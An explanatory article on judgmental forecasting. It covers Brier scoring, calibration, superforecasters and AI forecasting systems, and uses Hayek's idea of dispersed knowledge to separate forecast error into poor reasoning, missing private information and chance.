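# Which forecasting questions language models can answer from public data and which need dispersed private knowledge

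## What is a forecasting question, and how is an answer scored?

Judgmental forecasting is estimating how likely a future event is by gathering and weighing evidence. Governments, banks and manufacturers have long paid people to do this. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write answers in prose, can now do it too, and companies have begun to sell their forecasts. Some forecasting questions require only a careful enough reading of the public record. Others depend on facts that a few people know but have never published, or on know-how that nobody has written down. For those, reading the public record better may help very little.

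### Dates and rules

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with a date and written rules for settling the answer. Resolution is the moment when those rules settle it. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, describes a check called the Clairvoyance Test in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* and credits it to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitely whether the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would still have to ask what counts as decline. Metaculus suggests several narrower questions instead, including whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

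A forecaster who says something "might happen" can claim to have been right either way, because the phrase can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9 (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). Vague rules also make a question hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat (meat grown from cells) for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the wording didn't define a restaurant or what counted as selling something regularly, and an arbiter had to decide.

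Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, posted the question *How many total vehicles will Tesla deliver in 2026?* (2026). It closes at the end of the year, and Tesla's own press release for the fourth quarter decides the answer. Careful rules also cover unusual cases. In a betting market on Tesla's deliveries for the first quarter of 2026, whose terms appear on Accrue's page *How many Tesla deliveries in Q1 2026?*, the lowest bracket would win if the company published no figure by 31 May. Strictly speaking, traders were betting on what Tesla would announce, which is not quite the same as what it delivered.

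### Putting a number on a forecast

A forecaster answers with a probability from 0 (the event will certainly not happen) to 1 (it certainly will). The usual grade is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wanted a way to score rain forecasts that forecasters could not game. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that scores each yes/no question as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better.

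| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the error penalizes overconfidence heavily. Moving a forecast from 0.8 to 0.99 improves the score by about 0.04 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.34 if it does not.

A forecaster also gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes it is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while reporting 1 gives 0.20 and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25. In general, when the true probability is p, the expected score of a forecast f is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p. Brier (1950) remarked in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster who puts down only zeros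 and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". The second term, p(1 − p), remains even when the forecast is exactly p, and formal methods for splitting error into poor reasoning, missing information and chance start from it.

Published Brier scores can be hard to compare because they don't all use the same formula. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, such as rain and no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the modern score for a yes/no question. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament that produced the first superforecasters used the original formula, so its scores must be halved before they are compared with recent ones.

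Scores are also hard to compare because some sets of questions are easier than others. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for forecasting programs, 67% of the yes/no questions resolved No. A forecaster who answered 0.33 to every question would have scored about 0.22 without reading any of them, so a score a little under 0.25 is not evidence of skill. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question before ranking forecasters.

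Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% happen. Calibration is desirable, but it is not enough to make forecasts useful. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The ten actual forecasts scored better, at about 0.095, because they distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones.

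A single outcome is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose some events each have a true chance of 0.7, and one person forecasts 0.7 while another forecasts 0.6. The worse forecaster gets the better score three times in ten, and the average gap between their scores is only 0.01. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for a gap of that size to be two standard errors from zero, which is more than most companies ask of one kind in a year.

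### Four kinds of forecaster

The word "superforecaster" came out of Tetlock's research and now means a person selected for top accuracy in past tournaments. In 2005 Tetlock reported on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts in politics and economics, who had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. From 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five research programmes competed to give the most accurate probabilities on matters such as the oil price or clashes in the East China Sea. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Each year it put the top 2% of its forecasters together in elite teams. Tetlock and colleagues found that these forecasters did not slide back towards the average, contrary to the prediction of some experts who thought they had merely been lucky. Metaculus has a similar group, its Pro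 forecasters, whom it picks for their record and pays to set a human benchmark.

A crowd forecast combines the estimates of many people, most of whom were not specially selected. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent estimates more weight. Since 2016, this median has placed in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period, which few individuals could match. Crowds can still be wrong. On a Metaculus question by the user RyanBeck (2025) about Tesla's deliveries in early 2025, the crowd expected 357,000 vehicles, but the result was below 350,000.

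In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and trades at 95 cents, one can read the price as a probability of 0.95. EconoTimes reported in *December Fed Hike Contract Reaches 95% Implied Probability* (2026) that a contract on a rise in US interest rates in December 2026 had reached this price on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, up from the mid-70s earlier in November. Traders can profit by correcting a price they think is wrong, so they have a reason to use what they know.

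A language model usually forecasts as part of a system that also includes search tools, prompts and averaging steps. The programs that Metaculus runs in its own tournament are a simple example. Each one searches the internet, puts the news it finds into a prompt of about 30 lines along with the question and its rules, asks the model for a probability five times, and submits a combination of the five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, though the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

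### Who could know the answer?

Metaculus asked the programs in its spring tournament how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Tesla had compiled the estimates of 23 banks and brokers, which averaged 365,645 vehicles according to EVwire, a trade news service. On 2 April Tesla (2026) announced 358,023. The analysts, relying mostly on public evidence, were about 2% too high, whereas repeating the previous quarter's figure of 418,227 would have been 17% too high.

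Whether the remaining 2% matters depends on the question. If the question had been whether deliveries would pass 360,000, the analysts' median of 363,371 would have led to the wrong answer. People inside Tesla could follow orders and shipments week by week, and once the quarter closed on 31 March they could simply count the deliveries, though the public had not yet seen that count.

The second example is the US Federal Reserve's next decision on interest rates, due on 9 December 2026. All 93 economists whom Reuters polled at the start of December expected a rise of a quarter of a percentage point (*A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week*, International Business Times, 2026). They had the inflation figures, the minutes of the October meeting and a speech by one of the Fed's governors in favour of a rise, but no hint from the chair, Kevin Warsh, who refuses to give routine signals about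 coming decisions (*Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance*, EconoTimes, 2026).

Insiders know more here, but perhaps not much more. Each of the twelve policymakers who vote knows their own leaning and something of the others'. There are also private conversations. On 3 December President Trump said that Warsh had phoned him that morning to praise the economy, and the Fed declined to comment (ABC News, *Trump says Federal Reserve chair Warsh reached out to praise economic growth*, 2026). But the policymakers work largely from the same published statistics as everyone else, and there is no decision to leak until they vote. A bank failure just before the meeting could change the decision.

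Suppose a pump maker has ordered castings from a foundry for delivery by 15 March. "Will they arrive on time?" is a well-formed forecasting question, with a date and a simple rule for deciding the answer, and most manufacturers face one like it every week. But hardly any of the relevant information is public. The foundry's manager knows that a furnace is down. A salesperson there knows that a bigger customer's order now comes first. The pump maker's buyer has noticed that this foundry replies less often before a late delivery, though she might struggle to put this into words. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered in this way.

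No crowd or market will help the pump maker either. Metaculus accepts public questions only on notable topics. Someone with a question on another topic can post it privately and share it with people they know.

Suppose 10 of every 100 such orders arrive late. An outsider who knows only that rate will forecast 0.1 for every order and score 0.09. That is much better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, but the forecasts don't identify which orders are likely to be late. Now suppose someone with contacts at the foundries can pick out 10 orders of which 7 will be late. That person gives those orders 0.7 and the other 90 about 0.03, and scores 0.05. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and the outsider made no mistake in reasoning, but only the person with contacts can warn the firm in time to find another foundry.

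A forecaster can be uncertain for three reasons. They may have missed or misread public information, which is whatever an outsider could find and read by the date of the forecast, including market prices. They may lack private information, which some people know but have not published, like Tesla's count on 1 April. The rest is chance, or at least what nobody knew at the time, such as a storm that will close the road from the foundry. These categories can change over time: Tesla's count became public the next day, and a furnace breakdown that is a matter of chance in January becomes private information once it happens.

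Anyone who buys AI forecasts should care which of these a question depends on, because the product looks the same in every case. Users of FutureSearch's forecasting tool submit a question, its resolution criteria and a date, according to its guide *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*. The pump maker could submit its question as easily as a bank could submit one about interest rates, and get back an equally precise probability.

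Published accuracy figures come from questions that outsiders can work on, so the pump maker can't learn from them how well a system would forecast its castings. Karger and colleagues build ForecastBench from public datasets and from questions on forecasting sites and prediction markets. Among the market questions, they prefer those with heavy trading, which tend to be better written. This selection makes sense for a test, but it excludes questions that interest only one firm and its foundry. Evidence that a system matches superforecasters on ForecastBench is therefore relevant to the Tesla and Federal Reserve questions, but hardly at all to the one about the castings. A stronger model or a better search tool can reduce errors that come from reading public information badly, but it would still estimate the castings' delivery from the general rate of late deliveries unless somebody told it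 about the furnace.

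## What did Hayek mean by dispersed knowledge, and does his argument apply to forecasting?

Friedrich Hayek was an Austrian-born economist and one of the best-known opponents of central planning. He made his argument about dispersed knowledge in the essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), a reply to economists who thought a planning board could run an economy if it had good enough data. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) traces nearly all research on prediction markets back to this essay. But Hayek was writing about how to allocate resources such as tin, not how to estimate the probability of an event, and only part of his argument applies to forecasting.

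### The argument of 1945

Hayek argued that the facts an economic planner would need exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. If one person knew everybody's preferences, every resource and every way of using it, finding the best use would be a matter of logic, and economists had already worked out the mathematics. Because nobody ever knows all this, the real problem is how to use knowledge that no one holds as a whole. Hayek thought the dispute over planning depended on whether it is easier to get all the facts to one authority or to get each person the little extra information they need to fit their plans in with everyone else's.

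Hayek thought a central authority could perhaps be given scientific knowledge, because it can appoint experts. He was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Someone knows that a machine is standing idle, or that a warehouse holds surplus stock that would help if supplies failed. A shipper makes a living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Any of these people could state what they know in a sentence, but there are a great many such facts, they soon go out of date, and the people who know them can use them only if they have a say in the decision.

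Hayek argued that the authority could not collect the facts as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details. A table showing that a region's foundries have 15% spare capacity is no help to a pump maker who needs to know whether one furnace works. Hayek also thought that totals hide constant adjustment. Output looks steady because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. He concluded that such decisions had to stay with the "man on the spot".

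But the man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, so he relies on prices to adjust to changes elsewhere. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. A few people learn of this directly and switch resources, and the price rises. Other users of tin then economise without knowing why it has become scarcer. Demand shifts to the substitutes for tin, then to the substitutes for those. Hayek called this the "economy of knowledge" of the price system, and compared a producer to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He thought the adjustment was never perfect and worked less well when prices were rigid, though other terms of a contract could then change instead.

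### Patterns and particular events

Hayek's second argument, made in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964) and again in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), is about prediction itself. In an economy, as in much of biology, an outcome depends on many elements and how they connect. A scientist who wants to predict a particular event needs the facts about each element and can hardly ever get them. The scientist can instead make a pattern prediction, which describes the kind of order that will form but not what will happen to any one part of it. According to *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a study of Hayek's method, he thought that linguistics, geology and evolutionary biology were in the same position.

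Hayek thought averages couldn't solve this problem. He borrowed Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganised and organised complexity. A gas is unorganised, so it is enough to know how many molecules move at each speed. In an economy it also matters which elements are connected, so frequencies can't replace facts about individuals. An introduction to the 1964 essay, *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, highlights his example of a population of computers, where anyone who couldn't see the code would learn little from statistics.

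The lecture illustrates the point with a ball game between players of about equal skill. An observer who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can find those things out, so Hayek concluded that science could not predict it. But after watching for a while, the observer could still work out which game it was and what kinds of moves to expect.

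In his Nobel lecture, Hayek said that the difficulty in prediction lay in getting the facts. Once someone had them, he said, modern computers should make it easy to put them into the formulas and derive a prediction. The economist Daron Acemoglu has read Hayek's 1945 essay as an argument about computing power. The economist Lynne Kiesling disputes that reading in Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, and the lecture supports her. If Hayek was right, a forecaster who reasons better from the same facts has not removed the difficulty.

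### Four different obstacles

Discussions of Hayek often conflate four obstacles that limit a forecaster in different ways. All four can affect a forecast of whether a pump maker's castings will arrive by 15 March.

| Obstacle | In the castings question | Who could help the forecaster? |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered facts | A furnace is down | The foundry's manager, in one sentence |
| Tacit knowledge | The buyer senses that this foundry is about to be late | The buyer, who can give a probability but not her reasons |
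| Knowledge that arises only when someone acts | Which customer the foundry will put first if two want the same week | Nobody, until the foundry has to choose |
| Complexity | Whether a storm will close the road | Weather forecasters, but only a short time ahead |

The only difficulty with scattered facts is getting access to them. Once the manager tells the forecaster about the furnace, the forecaster can use that fact as well as the manager can, and perhaps better. The manager may prefer not to tell a customer, though. Hayek's examples of an idle machine, surplus stock and half-empty steamers are all facts of this kind.

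Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder uses but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named the idea, and his *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can't explain how she keeps her balance. A medical student who has learned the symptoms from a textbook can't diagnose patients until he has practised at the bedside. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking.

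Polanyi describes an experiment that is close to forecasting. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon learned to predict the shocks, but when the experimenters asked which syllables came before them, they named the wrong ones.

People can often give a forecast without being able to explain what it rests on. A buyer at a pump maker can say "70%" without being able to say why, and over enough orders the firm can compare her numbers with what happened and learn whether to trust them. Others can then use her forecasts even though her knowledge is tacit and they can't copy her method, but she has to look at every order herself.

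Tacit knowledge can sometimes be discovered. The experimenters had chosen which syllables came with shocks, and anyone with a record of the syllables and shocks could have worked out the rule. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, although he thought they were always incomplete. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI now extracts tacit knowledge on a large scale.

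Some knowledge doesn't exist until a person has to choose. Kiesling's example is a can of sparkling water. Few people could say offhand what they would pay for one, but at an airport, with the can at $1.99 and a free fountain nearby, they find out. Hayek took a similar view of competition in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He argued that nobody would hold a contest if they knew the winner in advance, and that competition between firms matters only insofar as its results are unpredictable.

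Nobody can give a forecaster such knowledge before it exists. Once the foundry has decided which customer comes first, somebody could pass the choice on. Until then, the choice is part of the question's irreducible uncertainty, the error that would remain even for someone who had all the information existing at the time. *Austrian Economics and Knowledge* (Bylund, 2026) draws a similar line by adding a time dimension to a classification of economic knowledge, to separate problems of knowledge from uncertainty. Some choices that haven't been made yet can still be predicted in total. A shop can predict its weekly sales of sparkling water fairly well from past weeks, even though each buyer decides at the counter.

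In a complex system, a forecast can fail even if the forecaster has every fact that anyone could collect. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the work that began chaos theory, showing that in some systems two almost identical starting points end up far apart. If small measurement errors in such a system double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Hayek's ball game is different, since he assumed that full information would probably settle it. Chaos limits weather forecasts, but how much it contributes to errors about prices, orders or elections is much less clear, because forecasters there are nearly always missing ordinary facts as well.

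### From allocating resources to estimating probabilities

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) splits Hayek's 1945 argument into a diagnosis and a claim about institutions. The diagnosis is that the relevant knowledge is scattered and tied to particular situations, and often changes too quickly to centralise. The institutional claim is that decisions must therefore be decentralised. Forecasters face the same scattered knowledge, but they don't allocate resources, so the institutional claim applies much less to them.

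The planner and the forecaster differ in how much they need to know. A planner has to make thousands of connected decisions at once, and needs to know what people want as well as what they have. A forecaster answering one question may need only two or three private facts, and can call the people who know them. Without those facts, the forecaster can still give a useful probability, like the outsider who knew only how often castings arrive late. Hayek's planner couldn't settle for a probability, because a machine has to go to one factory or another.

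Speed also matters less in forecasting. A fact that takes a week to reach the forecaster may lose little of its value if the question closes in three months, but it would be useless to a dispatcher deciding which ship to load this afternoon.

Hayek's objection to statistics holds for single cases but is much weaker for totals. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 orders, each with an independent 10% chance of arriving late. An outsider who knows only that rate should expect about 100 late deliveries, with a 95% chance that the total falls within about 19 of that number. The outsider can then easily answer whether more than 150 orders will be late, but not which ones. The constant adjustment that Hayek described makes totals steadier still. Hayek thought economists were wrong to overlook what causes this steadiness, but a forecaster can use it without understanding the cause.

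Hayek came close to conceding this in the 1968 lecture. He said that theories about economic totals are valuable as rules of thumb and often yield predictions that economists probably couldn't get in any other way. But he complained that the regularities sometimes fail and that economists can't tell from the theories when they will. That warning does apply to forecasting. The calculation about the 1,000 orders assumes that delays are independent, but a strike at one port could make 300 orders late together. A forecaster relying on the usual rate would be right for years and then badly wrong, and people at the port might have seen the strike coming.

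His argument about complex systems applies less well to forecasting. Hayek contrasted predicting the result of a ball game with predicting what kind of game it will be, and allowed for little in between. The probability that a team will win falls between the two. If two teams are evenly matched, an observer who knows nothing about the players' hearts and lungs should say 0.5. If one team has won 70 of its last 100 matches against similar opponents, 0.7 is a reasonable start. The observer can check such forecasts against results over a season.

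A forecaster can predict an event without deriving it from its causes. Hayek quoted with approval the sixteenth-century Spanish scholars who held that the mathematical price of a good depended on so many circumstances that only God could know it. That is an objection to calculating the price of tin from the plans and needs of everyone who uses it, but someone who wants a rough forecast of tomorrow's price can look up today's.

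The record of human forecasters supports a limited version of Hayek's doubts. Tetlock's experts struggled to beat simple statistical models, as Hayek would have expected, but the best tournament forecasters kept their lead on questions about particular events. He can fairly be read as claiming that forecasts of particular events will remain uncertain without the particular facts, but not that such events are impossible to predict.

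### What a published price gives away

Hayek's account of prices creates a second difficulty for anyone who cites him against AI forecasts, because prices are public. If a few people know that a mine is flooding and buy tin, the price rises to reflect some of what they know. A language model can then look up the price, even though it could never have found out about the flood itself. On a prediction market, the price is itself a forecast, which the model can copy. So dispersed knowledge doesn't necessarily make an outsider's forecast much worse than an insider's. It depends on whether the insiders, or people who have learned from them, are trading.

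A market price can't contain more information than the traders bring to it, because no aggregate of experts' beliefs contains more information than the beliefs themselves (*Collective intelligence in science*, 2026). Even when a price beats public forecasts, private information may explain only part of its lead. Crosier (2026) found in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* that market prices had about 10% less error than the best single public forecast but only 3–4% less than a well-weighted blend of public forecasts. Anyone who combined the public forecasts well could therefore have had most of the market's lead over the best single forecast.

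Prices also don't show why they changed. Hayek thought it "very significant" that users of tin don't need to know whether demand has risen or supply has fallen, since they should economise either way. A forecaster often does need to know, because a flooded mine may reopen by summer while a new industrial use may last for decades, and these imply different prices next year.

Suppose that in any month there is a 1% chance that a certain tin mine floods and a 3% chance that a new use for tin takes off, and that only these events would raise the price of tin by 10%. Someone who sees such a jump should raise their probability of a flood from 1% to about 25%, because about one in four of these jumps comes from a flood. The mine's manager knows whether the mine flooded, but an outsider can't become certain by studying the price more carefully.

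Forecasting also requires more accurate prices than Hayek's argument does. Galiani, in *AI at Your Side*, points out that prices can coordinate people even when they are wrong, as long as they move in the right direction. A price used as a probability must also be close to the right level. Suppose a contract trades at 0.4, good news justifies 0.6, and traders overreact and push it to 0.9. The price moved in the right direction, but its squared distance from the justified probability grew from 0.04 to 0.09, so a forecaster who copies the new price has a worse expected Brier score than one who kept the old price.

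People also need a reason to put their knowledge into the price. *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, by the economist Samuel Bowles, describes a price as both a message and a motivation, since people learn of a scarcity from it and are rewarded for responding. A model that copies a price uses the information in it but adds none. If every participant did the same, no new facts would enter the market. In an older dispute, John Maynard Keynes claimed that markets don't produce enough knowledge in the first place, and Butos (2003), in *Knowledge Questions*, argues that Hayek never properly answered him.

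Hayek's diagnosis therefore applies most strongly to questions about a particular case on which no informed person is trading. The pump maker's question about the castings is one of these. It has no market to consult, so its closest substitute for a price is the other terms of the contract, which Hayek mentioned when he wrote about rigid prices. If the foundry keeps its price the same but starts quoting ten weeks instead of six, the pump maker learns something about the foundry's furnaces or its order book, but not which. An AI forecasting system could use the longer quote too, but only if someone at the pump maker entered it.

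## How much of a forecast's error comes from poor reasoning, missing information or chance?

In the castings example, the outsider scored 0.09 and the person with contacts at the foundries scored 0.05, so the contacts reduced the error by 0.04. The remaining 0.05 comes from chance, or at least from things the contacts didn't know either. A forecaster who also misreads the public evidence adds more error, and some algebra can separate the three parts.

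### Splitting the Brier score

The split uses three probabilities for the same event. Let q be the forecast that somebody makes from public information. Let p be the best probability that public information allows: of all the events that look the same to an outsider, a share p will happen. Let r be the best probability for someone who has the private information as well. If o is the outcome (1 or 0) and E stands for the average over many questions, the expected Brier score of q is

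E[(o − q)²] = E[r(1 − r)] + E[(r − p)²] + E[(p − q)²]

The term E[r(1 − r)] is the error from chance, and it is irreducible if r accounts for every fact that anybody knew at the time. The term E[(r − p)²] is the error from missing private information, and E[(p − q)²] is the error from poor reasoning.

This holds because the error o − q equals (o − r) + (r − p) + (p − q). When the sum is squared, the squares of the three pieces give the three parts, and (o − r)² averages r(1 − r) for an event with probability r. The cross terms, which are products of two different pieces, average zero. Among cases that look alike even to the insider, r, p and q are fixed and the event happens in a share r of them, so o − r averages zero, and so does its product with either of the other pieces. Among cases that look alike to an outsider, p and q are fixed but r varies with the private facts. The average of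 r is p, because both equal the share of these cases in which the event happens, so (r − p)(p − q) also averages zero.

The argument requires q to rest on public information only. Its last step fails if the model's training data already contains the outcomes of the past events it is tested on, a fault known as leakage. The simpler split given earlier combines chance and missing private information into a single floor on error. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a short proof of a general version of that split and adds that no predictor, human or machine, can get below the floor.

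Suppose public information supports a probability of 0.3 that a company will close one of its plants this year. Someone in the finance department has seen the budget. The budget had a 25% chance of pointing to closure, which would raise the insider's probability to 0.9. Otherwise it would fall to 0.1. The insider's average probability, 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, must equal the public one. A language model that has read the news answers 0.4.

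| Forecast | Chance | Missing private information | Poor reasoning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider: 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Perfect reader of public information: 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Language model: 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Careless reader: 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

Chance adds 0.09 to the expected error, because 0.9 × 0.1 is 0.09 whether the budget makes the event likely or unlikely. Missing information adds 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12. Replacing the model with a perfect reader of the news would improve the score by 0.01, while letting the model talk to the insider would improve it by more than ten times as much. The careless reader would gain even more by switching to the model's forecast.

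The errors from chance and from missing private information always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that public information supports. That sum is 0.21 here, and it is the most that private information can improve the average score. This cap is only 0.0475 when p is 0.05, but 0.25 when p is 0.5. A small improvement can still be worth a lot of money, as it is to the pump maker with contacts at the foundries.

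### Three classes of question

Questions fall into three classes, depending on whether poor reasoning, missing private information or chance causes the largest part of the error.

Poor reasoning caused much of one language model's error in forecasting cancer trials. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports how well several models forecast whether large, late-stage trials would be completed, as about 75% were. Forecasting that overall rate for every trial gave an error score of 0.193, where lower is better. One of the models, DeepSeek, answered exactly 0 or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223. Rescaling its answers to fit how often trials were completed cut the score to 0.148 without adding any facts about individual trials, so at least a third of DeepSeek's error was avoidable. When the researchers asked about 150 of the trials six times each, DeepSeek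 switched between 0 and 100% on about a fifth of them. The evidence on those trials hadn't changed, so the switches were purely reasoning errors. Anthropic's Claude, also rescaled, scored 0.091, which would mean that more than half of DeepSeek's error was avoidable, unless Claude was recalling some of the results.

Once the first quarter of 2026 closed, people inside Tesla knew whether deliveries for the quarter had passed 360,000. Chance no longer contributed to forecast error, so all of a careful outsider's error came from not having seen the count.

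Whether a football match has an odd or even number of goals is largely a matter of chance. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to predict this before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, and the models were right 49.4% of the time. A coach who knew the line-ups and tactics could hardly have done better.

When poor reasoning limits a forecast, a better model helps, as does rescaling or averaging the current model's answers. When the missing information is private, the forecaster needs someone who has it or a way to get them to share it. When chance dominates, the sensible response is to prepare for both outcomes, for instance by lining up a second foundry.

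A question can change class over time, as the question about the castings does when the furnace breaks down. Its class also depends on who is forecasting, because error from poor reasoning depends on the forecaster, while error from missing information and chance depends on the event and the date. As language models get better at reading public evidence, their reasoning will limit fewer questions, and improving the models further will not remove a larger share of the remaining error.

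### What superforecasters do better

Researchers can't observe p or r for a real event, so they estimate each part of the error from patterns across many forecasts. The best-known attempt is *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), which fits a model of those three components, called BIN, to forecasts from the tournament that produced the first superforecasters.

They explain bias, information and noise with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. Someone with no information should say 0.25, which has an expected Brier score of about 0.19. Someone who sees the first toss will say 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads, for an expected score of 0.125. In the model, this variation counts as information because it follows the evidence. If the forecaster instead sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first,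 the forecasts still switch between 0 and 0.5, but the switching is unrelated to the outcome. This variation is noise, and it raises the expected score to 0.25, which is worse than the score with no information. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, as when someone believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time and says 0.36.

To estimate these quantities, the researchers assume that the sum of many signals, some still in the future, decides each event, and that each forecaster sees part of that sum mixed with irrelevant signals. They estimate information from how closely the forecasts move with the outcomes, and noise from the remaining variation. Separating the two requires many events, and more than a hundred is enough.

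Thirty days before resolution, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08 on a set of 140 questions, against 0.19 for untrained individuals. In the model, lower noise reduced the untrained group's expected score by 23.5%, lower bias by 15% and more information by only 8.1%. Untrained forecasters tended to overestimate the probability of change, though the status quo held in roughly four questions out of five. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their success more to discipline than to reading the news unusually well. They acknowledge that the noise term might include errors the model describes badly, though the model recovered the right values from simulated forecasts.

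Bias and noise both count as poor reasoning, since neither has any basis in the evidence. The BIN model's information term runs from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean knowing everything that will affect the outcome, including future events. Untrained individuals scored 0.32 and superforecasters 0.60. The gap between 0.60 and 1 combines chance, private facts and public facts that even the best forecasters missed, and the BIN model can't separate them.

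In one experiment, language models raised the information term just by reading better. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one open model on questions about news events, rewarding each copy with a different scoring formula. On 965 new questions, the copy trained on the Brier score and the copy trained on a logarithmic score both scored about 0.165, against 0.186 for the untrained model. The Brier-trained copy gained mostly in information, while the other became less noisy. Both worked from the same news summaries, so the extra information can only have come from using those summaries better. The result covers a single model, and the researchers have not yet compared it with human forecasters.

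Organisations can easily reduce noise by averaging several forecasts, because random errors cancel out. A companion study of crowds, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and incorporate more information.

The tournament probably understates what private information is worth to a company. Its sponsor, IARPA, chose questions on topics from bond yields to Arctic sea ice so that specialised knowledge would matter as little as possible. The three parts of the error would rank quite differently for a manufacturer's questions about its own suppliers.

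### Why life outcomes resist prediction

Forecasts can be poor even when forecasters have extensive data about each case. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised in 2017, drew on a study that had interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years. Entrants had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades or whether the household had suffered material hardship. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 submitted models predicted poorly, whether they used conventional methods or the latest machine learning. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) gives the best scores on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everybody and 1 is perfect. They were about 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and no more than 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Different teams also tended to mispredict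 the same children.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the children's outcomes were hard to predict. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from what the most accurate entry had predicted. They divide squared error into learning error, which corresponds to poor reasoning, and irreducible error, which is the variation among children whose survey records are identical. Irreducible error includes both chance and everything that people knew at the time but the survey didn't record. The interviews help to separate the two.

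Some of the surprises came from chance events that nobody could have known about when the predictions' data ended, at age nine. The grades being predicted were from age 15. In between, the father of a girl the researchers call Bella died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella's schoolwork suffered. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term studying in the basement, where he played video games. The survey happened to ask about that term, and he reported an average of 1.75 on a four-point scale, compared with a prediction of 3.15.

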